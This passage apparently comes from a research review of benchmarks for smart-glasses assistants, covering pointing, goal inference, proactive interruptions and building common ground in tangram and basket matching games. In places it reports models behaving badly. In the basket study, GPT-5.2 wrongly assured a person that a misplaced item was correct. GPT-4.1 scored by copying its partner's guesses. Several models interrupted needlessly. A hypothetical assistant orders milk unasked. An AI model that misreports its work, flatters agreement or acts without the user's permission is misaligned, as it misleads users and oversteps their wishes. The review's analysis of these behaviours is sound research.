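The table covers only real images and video. Scores are percentages.

| | EgoPoint-Bench | EgoPointVQA | EgoPoint-Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Image and question | Short video and question | Image, position of the hand and a phrase |
| Output | Answer | Choice of answer | Box around the object |
| Best general-purpose model | 72.0 | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| Best specially trained model | 72.0 | 68.1 | 93.9 |
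| People | 96.0 | No score | 91.8 |

The general-purpose models score about 70% on all three benchmarks, but the benchmarks test different tasks. EgoPoint-Ground most directly tests whether a model can find the object, although it gives the model the hand's position. EgoPoint-Bench is closer to what a user wants because it scores the answer, but a model can sometimes choose the wrong object and still answer correctly, for example when the user asks what a jacket is made of and both jackets in view are cotton. EgoPointVQA is the only one that tests a series of gestures, but without a human score, it is hard to tell how much models could still improve.

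The tests also leave out much of what happens when people point. In the real recordings, the volunteers knew they were supposed to point at something. EgoPoint-Bench uses the sharpest frames from those recordings, while a user's glasses might capture a blurred hand or miss it altogether. EgoPoint-Ground covers only conventional pointing with the index finger, so it doesn't show how models would handle a wave of the hand towards a shelf. About 14% of its images are negative samples, which test whether a model can decline to choose a target. An assistant needs that ability because hands often appear in egocentric video, usually doing something other than pointing.

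These scores may already be out of date. The newest models with published results on EgoPoint-Bench appear to be Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and both have successors. Models have quickly improved at a related skill, selecting small targets accurately on a computer screen. On *PointerBench* (2026), which measures this skill, GPT-5 scored 23.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7% and Claude Fable 5 83.2%. Newer models may therefore be better at marking an object's exact position once they have identified the one the user means. But PointerBench describes its targets in words and has no hands in its images, so it can't show whether these models would choose the honey or the mustard.

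## Can an assistant infer a goal the user has not stated?

Goal inference means using a user's behaviour and the context to predict what they want done, with or without a spoken request. If a user points at honey, the assistant must still infer whether they want its price, its ingredients or a recipe. When the user has said nothing, the assistant must also decide whether they want anything from it.

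### Needs that imply an object

*Visual Intention Grounding for Egocentric Assistants* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the right object from a remark like the cook's "my hands are covered in dough". In one example, the user says "I need a little boost to reach the sink", and the model should draw a box around a chair.

The EgoIntention dataset has 26,384 images from Ego4D. Each image comes with one sentence about an ordinary use of an object, such as fixing a wobbly table leg with a hammer, and one about an unusual use, such as sheltering from the rain under a backpack. GPT-4 wrote the sentences and people checked them. Annotators also marked other objects that would meet the need, and a box around any of these counted as correct.

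In the best untrained method, GPT-4 chose a type of object and a separate detector found it. This method was right 46.6% of the time for ordinary uses and 23.6% for unusual ones, or 35.1% overall. MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model that did both steps itself, scored 19.9%. After Sun and colleagues trained it to name the object before drawing a box around it, it scored 47.3%.

Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be in locating the object. When the request named the object, MiniGPT-v2 scored 40.8% before training and 52.2% after. Training closed most of the gap in scores between requests that stated a need and requests that named an object, but the model still failed to find almost half of the named objects.

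The words of a request can also mislead a model. In one example, a user wants to gather "my phone and belongings" and needs a handbag, but models tend to select the phone. Such errors made up 3% to 7% of the untrained MiniGPT-v2's answers. Far more often, it chose something that was in neither the request nor the picture, in 30% of answers about ordinary uses and 58% of those about unusual ones. Training cut both figures by more than half. These models are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better.

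GPT-4 was given a picture with a marked object and made up a need that the object could meet, in this case a boost to reach the sink. Nobody in the footage had that need. The test therefore measures whether a model can work out what a stated need implies, which is easier than working out what a particular person needs.

### Guessing what the user wants done

In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) avoided invented needs by giving people goals before filming them. Their benchmark, Meta's WAGIBench, has 3,477 recordings by 348 participants, who wore Aria research glasses and followed 165 scripts. The recordings average about 30 seconds and total 29 hours.

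In one script, the participant puts something in a recycling bin while holding back an item of a different type. The correct goal is to search for whether the second item can be recycled. Participants chose the item themselves, so a model has to infer the details as well as the kind of action. About two thirds of the goals are searches. Others include setting a timer, adding to a shopping list and sending a message.

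The model can receive video, an audio transcript, data from seven apps such as the calendar and messages, and a history. The history consists of written summaries of up to five earlier recordings by the same participant.

One multiple-choice test offers four possible goals. In the hard version, the wrong options resemble the right one. If the right answer is to search for how to train a dog to sit, a wrong option might be to search for how to care for a tree. In the easy version, a wrong option might be to play a guided meditation. People scored 93% on the hard version and 97% on the easy one, while the best model scored 84% and 91%. This comparison covers only the 584 recordings in which video and sound were enough to infer the goal, because people found the app data and histories hard to read.

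In the other test, the model has to write the goal itself. A language model then gives it 1 point if it is very relevant, 0.5 if it is borderline and 0 if it is irrelevant. These are the results for the whole dataset, with all four inputs:

| Model | Multiple choice | Average score for written goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.5% | 0.40 |
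| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.5% | 0.25 |

The top score of 0.55 is an average, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model produced relevant goals 55% of the time, as Veerabadran and colleagues describe it. A model whose goals were very relevant 40% of the time and borderline 30% of the time would also score 0.55.

Multiple choice is easier mainly because the model only has to choose among the goals it is given. A model that sees a piece of styrofoam beside a bin can pick the option about recycling without having thought of it, and can rule out those about dogs and trees. Without options, it has to come up with that goal from everything a person might want to do with styrofoam. The smallest model could often recognise the right goal but rarely produce it. A user doesn't give an assistant four options, or the list of possible goals that inverse planning relies on.

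A written test could also be too strict, because several goals may suit the same scene. The judge was therefore given the script's cues as well as the intended goal, and could give full marks to a different goal that fitted. When it compared two written goals, its choice matched a human rater's 76.8% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (75.2%). So the judge seems an adequate substitute for a human rater, though human raters often disagree about which written goal is better.

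The researchers tested people only on multiple choice. Someone who watched the same 30 seconds and had to say in their own words what the wearer wanted would also get some wrong, so a score of 0.55 may be closer to human performance than it looks. But some of the models' errors were clearly avoidable. In one recording, a man says he is looking for his keys, but the speech recogniser returned an empty transcript, so the model had to guess without the most useful clue.

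### What app data and history add

Veerabadran and colleagues compared models that had only video with models that also had sound, app data or history, using recordings whose scripts made the extra input relevant. The extra input improved scores by up to 35% on multiple choice and 30% on written goals.

Sound helped more than app data or history, probably because the useful parts of those were harder to find. For example, the only relevant item in all seven apps might be a message asking whether Rosie has been fed. Scores rose by up to 12% when the researchers supplied only the relevant app data, and by up to 5.6% when they supplied only the relevant history. Large models gained less because they were already better at ignoring irrelevant data. Small and medium-sized models were distracted when they received all four inputs, which is a problem for glasses because small models are the most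 likely to run on the device.

The scripts make it possible to know the right answer, but they probably also make it easier to guess. The scriptwriters chose cues that pointed to the goal, and someone told to look at an empty pasta box may look at it more obviously than someone who has just run out of pasta. The researchers also cut 155 hours of acceptable footage to 29 by removing the parts outside the script, whereas a real assistant would have to find the relevant 30 seconds itself.

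A language model wrote the app data, which protected the participants' privacy. When the data was meant to be relevant, the model wrote it from the script's cue, so it always contained the clue, which may have been unusually clear. The data for each recording also averages less than 9 kilobytes. A real phone holds far more, and may contain no message about Rosie. App data could therefore help less in ordinary use than these results suggest.

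Every recording also contains a goal. Veerabadran and colleagues assume that the user starts each interaction, so their benchmark can't test whether a model would recognise that someone wants nothing.

### When wearers report their own intent

In *EgoIntrospect*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let people decide what to ask for. Sixty participants recorded more than 180 hours of their activities while wearing eye-tracking glasses and sensors on the wrist and finger. When they wanted something from an assistant, they said "Hey Assistant" and made the request aloud. Within a week, they watched the video and described the response they had expected.

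In one test, the researchers muted the user's request in a clip and asked models to pick it out of four options. The clip runs from 30 seconds before the request to 30 seconds after it. Gemini wrote the three wrong options to suit the same scene. For someone in front of a painting, the options might include questions about its history, the people in it and its cultural origins, all sensible things to ask about.

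Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.3%, while people scored 79.3% on a sample of the questions. No other model reached 60%, and GPT-4o scored 39.1%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because a Gemini model wrote the options.

Gaze helped little here, raising Kimi K2.5's score from 43.3% to 45.3% and leaving Qwen3-VL-8B's almost unchanged. Adding a transcript of what people said around the time of the request raised the scores further, to 48.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 40.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gained nearly 11 points. This may be because gaze mostly shows which object interests someone, while conversation is more likely to reveal why. But the transcript includes the half minute after the request, which an assistant wouldn't have when it had to guess.

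People identified the scripted goal 93% of the time in WAGIBench's hard test, but identified the wearer's own request only 79% of the time in EgoIntrospect. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but lower accuracy on wearers' own requests is unsurprising, because scriptwriters choose goals that an onlooker can infer, while wearers ask for whatever they want.

A high score means different things depending on who supplied the "true" intent. In one of EgoIntrospect's examples, a wearer finds that some ginger is rotten and asks the assistant to add fresh ginger to the shopping cart. A language model labelling the same video might have put down that the wearer wanted a recipe or wanted to know whether the ginger was safe to eat. If that label were used as the correct answer, another model could score well by predicting how language models label kitchen scenes, and still be wrong about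 what this wearer wanted.

Self-reports have weaknesses too. The participants knew that the study needed requests, so they may have made some they otherwise wouldn't have. Their later descriptions may also include afterthoughts. But only the wearer can report having wanted to be left alone. Participants marked the periods when they didn't want to be interrupted, and one explained that they were admiring some flute music, when a camera might have shown only a person standing still, apparently with nothing to do.

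### Deciding whether to speak

An assistant that speaks without being asked can intervene when the user doesn't need help or miss a moment when they do. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoServe, a benchmark that tests for both errors. It has about 128 hours of video, marked with more than 3,000 moments when help would be appropriate, and the model receives no instructions from the user.

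The ten categories of help require different amounts of memory. A warning about a hazard needs only the current scene, and a correction may need the last few minutes. A reminder about an unfinished task can need several hours, and advice about a habit can need several days.

An intervention counts as a hit only if it belongs to the right category and comes close enough to a marked moment. The tolerance is 10, 25 or 60 seconds, depending on which dataset the video comes from. The score combines precision, P, the share of the assistant's interventions that are hits, with recall, R, the share of marked moments that it catches:

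F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

False interventions lower P and missed ones lower R. GPT-5-mini scored 4.7% overall. EgoMemo, the researchers' own system, scored 8.0% using the same model with a searchable memory of what the camera has recorded. An assistant that spoke 100 times during a video with 100 marked moments would score 8.0% if it hit eight of them. EgoMemo did best at suggesting the next step in a task (24.7%). Its memory also let it connect the scene to events from earlier sessions, but it scored only 4.9% at this, compared with zero for GPT-5-mini alone.

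These scores probably understate how useful the interventions were. Gemini proposed the marked moments from existing descriptions of the videos, and people checked them. Several days of video must contain many other moments when a remark would be reasonable, and the model can't predict which ones Gemini chose. A helpful reminder also counts as false if it is two minutes late or in the wrong category. But nobody asked the wearers whether they would have welcomed the help, so even a remark scored as correct might have annoyed them.

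### Watching a task the user has named

The decision should be easier when the user has asked for guidance on a particular task, such as making an espresso. The assistant then knows the overall goal and has to infer when the user needs help with it. In *Plan, Watch, Recover*, Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with EgoProactive, a set of 700 short videos of people doing scripted tasks in Ray-Ban Meta glasses. In some scripts, participants had to skip a step, change the order or use the wrong thing, and then correct the mistake. A larger benchmark, Pro2Bench, adds videos from five older datasets, for a total of 42,275 moments at which the model must interrupt or stay silent.

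Kundu and colleagues use two scores. One measures timing:

G-Mean F1 = √(F1 for interruptions × F1 for silences)

One metric gives zero to a model that always interrupts or never does. The other, the Proactive Quality Score, also measures how good the advice is. At each moment, a model gets 1 point for correctly staying silent, between 0 and 1 for a correct interruption, depending on the advice, and 0 for a false or missed interruption. The final score is the average across all moments.

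No untrained model averaged more than 0.51 for timing or 0.37 for quality. Most interrupted too much, and GPT-5.2 was almost never silent when it should have been. The researchers then trained a two-part system. One model keeps a list of the steps and what each should look like, while the other watches the video and decides when to speak. The version based on Llama 4 averaged 0.76 for timing and 0.63 for quality.

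The improvement was much smaller on EgoProactive, where the Llama 4 system scored 0.57 and 0.43, the same as the untrained Claude Opus 4.6. This may be because a vision-language model helped to label the other five datasets, four of which the researchers used for training. The system could have learned patterns in that model's labels as well as when people need help. Silence is correct at 46% of the test moments in EgoProactive, so an assistant that never spoke would score about 0.46 for quality, higher than either system.

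A quality score that rewards silence this much can make a useless assistant look good, so Kundu and colleagues report it alongside the timing score. The result is still concerning because people doing a task need no comment most of the time, so an assistant in ordinary use would have even more opportunities to interrupt needlessly than in the benchmark.

The scripted mistakes show how hard the balance is to strike. The table gives the percentage of these mistakes at which each model interrupted, with and without a model-generated list of steps. Llama 4 was trained separately for each condition.

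| Model | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4, after training | 68.1 | 78.7 |

Without a plan, GPT-5.2 caught nearly every mistake because it interrupted almost constantly. With a plan, the untrained models interrupted much less and missed most of the mistakes. Training largely solved this, but the advice still averaged only 2.7 out of 5. When the researchers replaced the system's own plan with the correct one, it caught 99.6% of mistakes and its advice averaged 4.8. Most of its errors therefore came from errors in its plan of what the user should be doing.

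### Moving on too early

Even recognising that someone has finished a step is difficult. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people doing practical tasks with a headset that gave the next instruction only when asked. The researchers marked when each of 1,179 steps was complete, then tested whether models could have given the next instruction unprompted.

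The researchers measured how much waiting the assistant would have saved. If it could have spoken 10 seconds before the user moved on but spoke 8.5 seconds before, it saved 85% of the possible time. They also counted how often the assistant moved on before the step was complete, which they consider the most serious error because it can confuse users and cause mistakes.

| Method | Possible time saved | Steps where it moved on too early |
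|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking video every second | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check | 31.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, checking an image every second | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Timer set to an expert's time | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Timer set to an expert's time plus 10 seconds | 23.6% | 18.7% |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the video every second, 82.6% of its answers were right, yet it moved on too early in almost half of the steps. A single wrong "yes" was enough to make it move on. If a model has a 1% chance of wrongly saying "yes" each second and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during a 27-second step is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. An assistant that continuously decides whether to speak therefore needs to be far more accurate than one that answers a single question.

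In the more cautious method, the model estimated how long the step would take and checked again when that time was up, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. A timer with no camera did better than several of the models, though it relied on knowing how long an expert had taken. All of these tests used recordings, so they don't show how people would have reacted to being hurried.

### Changing and cancelling requests

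Users also change their minds. Someone might ask their smart glasses to alert them when the kettle boils, then decide to watch it themselves. *IPIBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow such changes, using 3,738 items based on 1,831 first-person and third-person videos. In these items, users add, edit and cancel standing requests, and sometimes ask an unrelated question in between.

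The assistant has to respond within one second of the right moment, and an item with several parts counts as correct only if every part is. People averaged about 95% to 97% on the three groups of tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged 23% to 29% and Gemini 3 Pro 20% to 29%. The one-second limit explains some of the models' low scores, since a two-second delay wouldn't matter much for a kettle. But when Gemini 3 Pro mistimed its response to a simple request, it was too early 93% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 was early and late about equally often.

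Failures on cancellation are more worrying because the user has said exactly what they want. After a cancellation, the model must stop responding to the event it was watching for. GPT-5.4 succeeded 38% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 19%, compared with 98% for people. Li and colleagues then added software that kept an up-to-date list of active requests, along with a check on the timing of responses. Together, these raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 52%. In tests with a smaller model, the list accounted for most of the improvement on cancellations.

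The successors to the models in these three studies may be better at timing. An explicit list would still be a sensible precaution, because a developer can check that a cancelled request has been removed.

### Should an assistant act on a goal the user has not stated?

The main argument for inferring unstated goals is that it saves users effort. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that current assistants need users to spell out what they want, and suggest that goal inference could particularly help people with disabilities. Unprompted help can also reach people who don't know they need it, especially beginners. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes glasses that offer step-by-step help unprompted, and 12 of the 20 people in its user study had never done their assigned task before.

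An assistant that guesses at unstated goals will often be wrong, though less often as models improve. Even a correct guess can be unwelcome. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes an assistant that commented on players' moves in a game. Four of the ten players complained about its interruptions, and one said it gave them the answer before they asked. Yet several of the same players liked its explanations when they had requested them. The study was small, and people playing a game may be unusually keen to work things out for themselves, though a cook learning a recipe might feel the same way.

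A user may also have a goal without wanting the assistant to act on it. A person who keeps glancing at a cake in a shop window may well want it, but may not want their smart glasses to order it, perhaps because they are trying to eat less sugar. An assistant that infers goals from behaviour can detect the desire but miss the person's decision to resist it.

Another drawback of unprompted help is that the assistant has to watch continuously to know when to offer it. Andrist and colleagues warn that employers could use the same technology to monitor workers and press them to work faster.

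Zhang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both recommend weighing the expected benefit of an intervention against the disruption it causes. This is reasonable, but current benchmarks give little idea of how much harm an interruption does. The Proactive Quality Score, for instance, treats a needless remark and a missed mistake as equally bad. In a kitchen, the remark might distract the cook for a moment, while the mistake might ruin dinner. During a conversation or a piece of music, the interruption could easily be worse.

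Users could set some of this balance themselves. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* suggests that users might want detailed guidance while learning and only occasional reminders later. It cautions that dismissing a suggestion once doesn't express a permanent preference, and that accepting one doesn't prove it helped. Zhang and colleagues add that users should be able to see which cue prompted an intervention and turn off that kind of inference.

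Much of the disagreement depends on what the assistant does with its guess. If a user has asked for help making an espresso, pointing out a skipped step serves a stated goal, and occasional false alarms are easy to ignore. If the assistant orders milk because a carton looks empty, it does something the user never asked for and may have to undo. GPT-4.1's written goals averaged only 0.55 on WAGIBench, even though every recording contained a goal and cues chosen to reveal it. A better model would order the wrong thing less often, but it would still lack the user's permission to order anything.

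## Do models build common ground with a person over time?

An assistant that misjudges what its user wants could do better later if it learned from the correction. People do this with each other, as the tangram pairs did when they settled on short names. Someone who regularly uses smart glasses might hope that "the good knife" or "the usual milk" would eventually be enough to identify the object. To test whether models can develop such shorthand, researchers have mostly had people and models play versions of the tangram matching game.

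### Twelve baskets, four rounds

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired a director with a matcher and tried every combination of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the two roles. The director saw pictures of 12 baskets in a set order and described them one at a time in a text chat. The matcher saw the same baskets mixed with six others, could ask questions, and had to put the right 12 in order. Few baskets have their own names, so partners had to invent them. Each pair kept the same roles for four rounds, with the same 12 baskets in a new order each time, and 89 pairs finished.

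| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Human pairs got over 90% right by the fourth round and used about 75 fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for one of the baskets. Another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which makes sense only to a partner who remembers working on it.

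Pairs of models fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round, and didn't use fewer in later rounds. The AI matcher typically repeated the whole description when it placed a basket, and often asked for confirmation it didn't need.

When the model described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell quickly. At the average rate of decline, it would have been about 40% by the fourth round. In one game, the person asked a string of questions to tell two similar baskets apart and chose correctly in the first two rounds. In the third round, the model described the wrong basket, which was shaped like a cat's head. In the fourth, it described a basket the person had already placed. When the person pointed this out, the model replied that the placement was correct. Some people gave up asking questions.

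When the person described the baskets and the model matched them, pairs used more words and turns than in any other arrangement, and their accuracy didn't improve. This arrangement is the closest to a user asking smart glasses about "this one", while a model describing things to a person is more like an assistant guiding someone through a recipe. People rated the model's capability at 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5, depending on their role, and human partners' at 4.7 to 4.8.

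### Did the model really have no such ability?

Zeng, Li and colleagues go further than their evidence supports when they conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". To get quick replies, they ran the main experiment with the model's built-in reasoning switched off, though the prompt asked it to write brief notes before each message. They then ran a few more games between two copies of the model with reasoning switched on. The table shows the percentage of baskets placed correctly.

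| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Low | 100 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Medium | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| High | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100 |

With 12 baskets, 91.7% means one mistake. The researchers treat the lack of a steady rise as a weakness in the models, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 correct has almost no room to improve. They ran each condition at most twice, and never with a human partner. The results suggest that accuracy between two copies of the model needn't decline, but they don't show how reasoning would affect a game with a person. The models also remained wordy, using 1,134 to 1,809 words in the final round.

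The instructions may have been a bigger problem. In every round, the prompt told the model that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although they were the same 12 in a new order. A director that took this literally would have no reason to reuse a name. Also, unlike a person, who could remember both the text and the pictures from earlier rounds, the models had only the text, so they could look up a name but not see what it had referred to.

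Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, corrected both problems in June. They ran 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, kept the pictures from past rounds in the prompt, and told the models that the baskets recurred. Accuracy stayed high over five rounds. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most, but much of the original decline probably came from the way the first experiment presented the task. Some of it also came from directors describing baskets in the wrong order, a list-following mistake that a director could make even while using good names.

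The finding about length held up better. When prompted to be "concise but informative", GPT-5.2 still averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 averaged 710, and both wrote only modestly less as the game went on. The models could evidently keep identifying the right baskets, but success in one round didn't lead them to write much less in the next.

### Learning with a copy, and with a person

The follow-up games did not show how a model with reasoning switched on would do with a human partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting. Partners took turns describing 10 tangrams, each of which came up five times. After every description, both partners learned which figure the matcher had picked and whether the choice was right.

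| Pair | Accuracy, first time through | Accuracy, fifth time through | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 by the end |

The improvement between copies of GPT-5 is good evidence that a model can use shared history. The copies got barely half of the figures right at first, so they can't have succeeded later just because they already described tangrams the same way. They must have learned something from earlier turns. Older models may have been worse at this. *TRACE* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds with tangrams, while pairs of five earlier models formed no comparable conventions.

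GPT-5 reached 99% with a copy of itself but only about 70% with a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a similar way of seeing the figures before they can agree on names. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions used only a resemblance, such as an ice skater. Between copies of GPT-5, just 5% did, and most of the rest listed shapes or combined shapes with a resemblance. With a human matcher, GPT-5 was also not significantly more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that hadn't.

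In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to say what the figures resembled, to be very brief, and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages in pairs with GPT-5 became as short as those between people, GPT-5 began to favour wording that had worked before, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. Accuracy rose only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs, so style was only a small part of the problem.

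The basket study gives weak support to the idea that partners need to see things alike. It ran one or two games for each combination of models and roles. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended on 50%, whichever was the director. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended on 8% when GPT-5.2 was the director and 63% when it was the matcher. Tests between copies of one model are therefore a poor guide to how it will do with a user, who may see a scene differently.

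The tangram game was a limited test because the matcher couldn't reply. A person unsure about GPT-5's description couldn't ask "the one with the raised arm?", so the game left out most of the exchange that people use to repair misunderstandings. Human pairs faced the same restriction and still reached 93%, which suggests they misunderstood each other less.

### The same words without an agreement

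Two partners who use the same words for a figure may have agreed on them, or each may have been likely to choose them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared how 42 human pairs and 45 pairs of GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting described tangram figures. To separate the two explanations, they built artificial pairs by matching one pair's conversation about a figure with another pair's conversation about the same figure at a similar stage. The speakers in an artificial pair both had experience with the figure, but not with each other.

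If partners agree on names, their words should match more closely in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among people, about one turn in five contained a term the partners shared, and the odds of this were nearly seven times higher in real pairs. For GPT-5, 98% of turns contained a shared term in both real and artificial pairs, because both copies wrote long descriptions from the same vocabulary. Its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for people.

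A small effect of shared history might not show up in a measure so close to 100%, and the models had little chance to shorten their descriptions. The researchers stopped a game whenever a director gave away the target's label, so each figure came up only 1.7 times on average in the models' games, compared with 3.9 in people's. But people had already begun shortening their descriptions by the second mention, whereas GPT-5 barely had. The models succeeded 95% of the time overall, but they failed more often in later rounds, when they had more history to draw on and also more text to keep track of.

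Like matching words, a high score doesn't always show that a model has built common ground. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) ran 150 games in which two copies of a model each had three photographs and had to work out which ones they shared. GPT-4.1 averaged 15.0 points out of 18, close to people's 16.6. But it used 800 words in 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns, offering a little at a time and checking as they went.

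GPT-4.1 earned some of its points by copying its partner's guesses. In some rounds, the correct answers happened to be the same for both players, so a player could score well by copying. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher, out of a possible 6, in these rounds, while people's scores hardly changed. A revised prompt that warned against revealing guesses reduced the difference to about a quarter of a point. An assistant with this habit could seem to understand its user well only because it agrees with everything the user says.

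Models have also struggled to learn the names a pair uses for pictures by listening. The earlier report on overhearing, *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave seven models the transcripts of ten human pairs who had matched pictures of baskets and dogs without error. The larger commercial models, including GPT-4o, got between 46% and 77% right. They didn't consistently improve as they read more rounds by the same pair, although they could read each conversation in full before answering. Human overhearers in the 1989 experiment had to keep up with a recording, and those who started listening in the third round still got 68% to 73% right.

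These results conflict with *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, in which models improved quickly when they had relevant earlier exchanges. According to Zeng, Paige and colleagues, the improvement was greatest when those exchanges were about the same target, so models may struggle to find the useful parts of a long transcript. The models in the overhearing tests are also several generations old.

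### Shorter names on request

Models can use short names if someone tells them to. In half of the June games, Zeng, Paige and colleagues replaced the request to be concise with instructions adapted from Jones and colleagues, such as to use only one or two words in later rounds. GPT-5.2 then used 63% fewer words and GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer. GPT-5.5's descriptions fell from about five words per basket in the first round to under three in the fifth, with names like "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and it still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 92.5% by the last round. In some of the less successful games, the pair kept a name such as "dark round basket" that also fitted other baskets.

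The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, including reply format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also doubt that the short names reflect common ground. People shorten a name once their partner has accepted it, but GPT-5.5 did so because of an instruction in its prompt, and its partner was another copy of GPT-5.5. A person who hasn't accepted "rect picnic" might not understand it.

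Training may work better than instructions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes training language models on examples of people shortening their expressions. The models improved on text-only tasks unlike the training data, but still formed conventions less than people do. Jones and colleagues cite another experiment that rewarded a model for being understood and penalized it for long messages. That model formed conventions with human listeners, though the model was always the describer. The penalty gives the model an incentive to be brief, which it otherwise lacks because generating more words takes it no effort.

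### What seeing the work adds

In most of these games, neither partner could see what the other was doing. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) varied whether the helper could see the worker's progress in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. They used a version of Gergle and colleagues' puzzle, in which the worker follows the helper's instructions to choose and place 4 of 24 patterned pieces. Forty people each solved a series of four puzzles with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. For half of the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the board whenever the worker reported a move.

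Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles, but neither group improved over the four puzzles, even though the same pieces reappeared. In one game, a person told the model to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to correct it again.

Without a shared view, human pairs usually talk more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer corrections. When one worker asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece instead of asking the worker to describe what they had done.

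People did adapt to the model. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by their identification numbers in its messages, and some people began to do the same, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". This was a kind of shared convention, but people had to look up or remember the numbers. Users of smart glasses may similarly learn which phrases work with their assistant, which would make it more reliable without it learning anything about them.

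The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs for comparison. GPT-4.1 was already old when the results came out, and the researchers warn that newer models may behave differently.

### From a chat window to a kitchen

In all of these experiments, the models wrote or read text about still pictures, often of objects that lack everyday names. Someone in a kitchen can usually say "the whisk". Agreed names would matter mainly for things that are hard to tell apart, such as two similar knives, or things the household has its own name for. A user can also hold up an object or point to it, which a director in a text chat can't do. These differences should make it easier to build common ground through smart glasses than in a text chat.

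Other differences make common ground harder to build. The models in these games had clean pictures and an exact transcript of a session that lasted about an hour. An assistant in smart glasses would have blurred images, speech recognition errors, and gaps when the camera was off, and its user might refer to something from last week. Wordiness would also be more of a nuisance, because a listener can't skim a long message. At 150 words a minute, the 1,355 words that two copies of GPT-5.2 used in the first round of baskets would take nine minutes to say, compared with about three for a human pair.

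The percentages therefore can't predict how often an assistant would fetch the right knife. The experiments are more informative about habits that could carry over to speech, such as repeating full descriptions, failing to retain corrections, and agreeing too readily. Researchers would need to test for those habits with current models, real users and a live camera, preferably over several weeks.

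### "The one I used before"

Partners in the matching games also never use the objects they discuss. They can refer back to what they said about a basket, but not to a time they used it. Suppose someone building a bookcase has two screwdrivers and asks their smart glasses, "where's the one I used before?" The assistant has to work out from the conversation that "one" means a screwdriver, then find the times when the user was using one. "Before" could mean a minute ago or the last time they did this step. After choosing a screwdriver, the assistant has to find where the user put it down.

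*LongEgoRefer* (Kato, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find a described object in a long video. The benchmark has 1,498 descriptions of objects in 433 Ego4D videos, which average 45 minutes. The object is visible in only 1.3% of the frames, or about 35 seconds of an average video. A model reads the description and picks the stretch of video that shows the object. A separate program then draws a box around the object in each frame.

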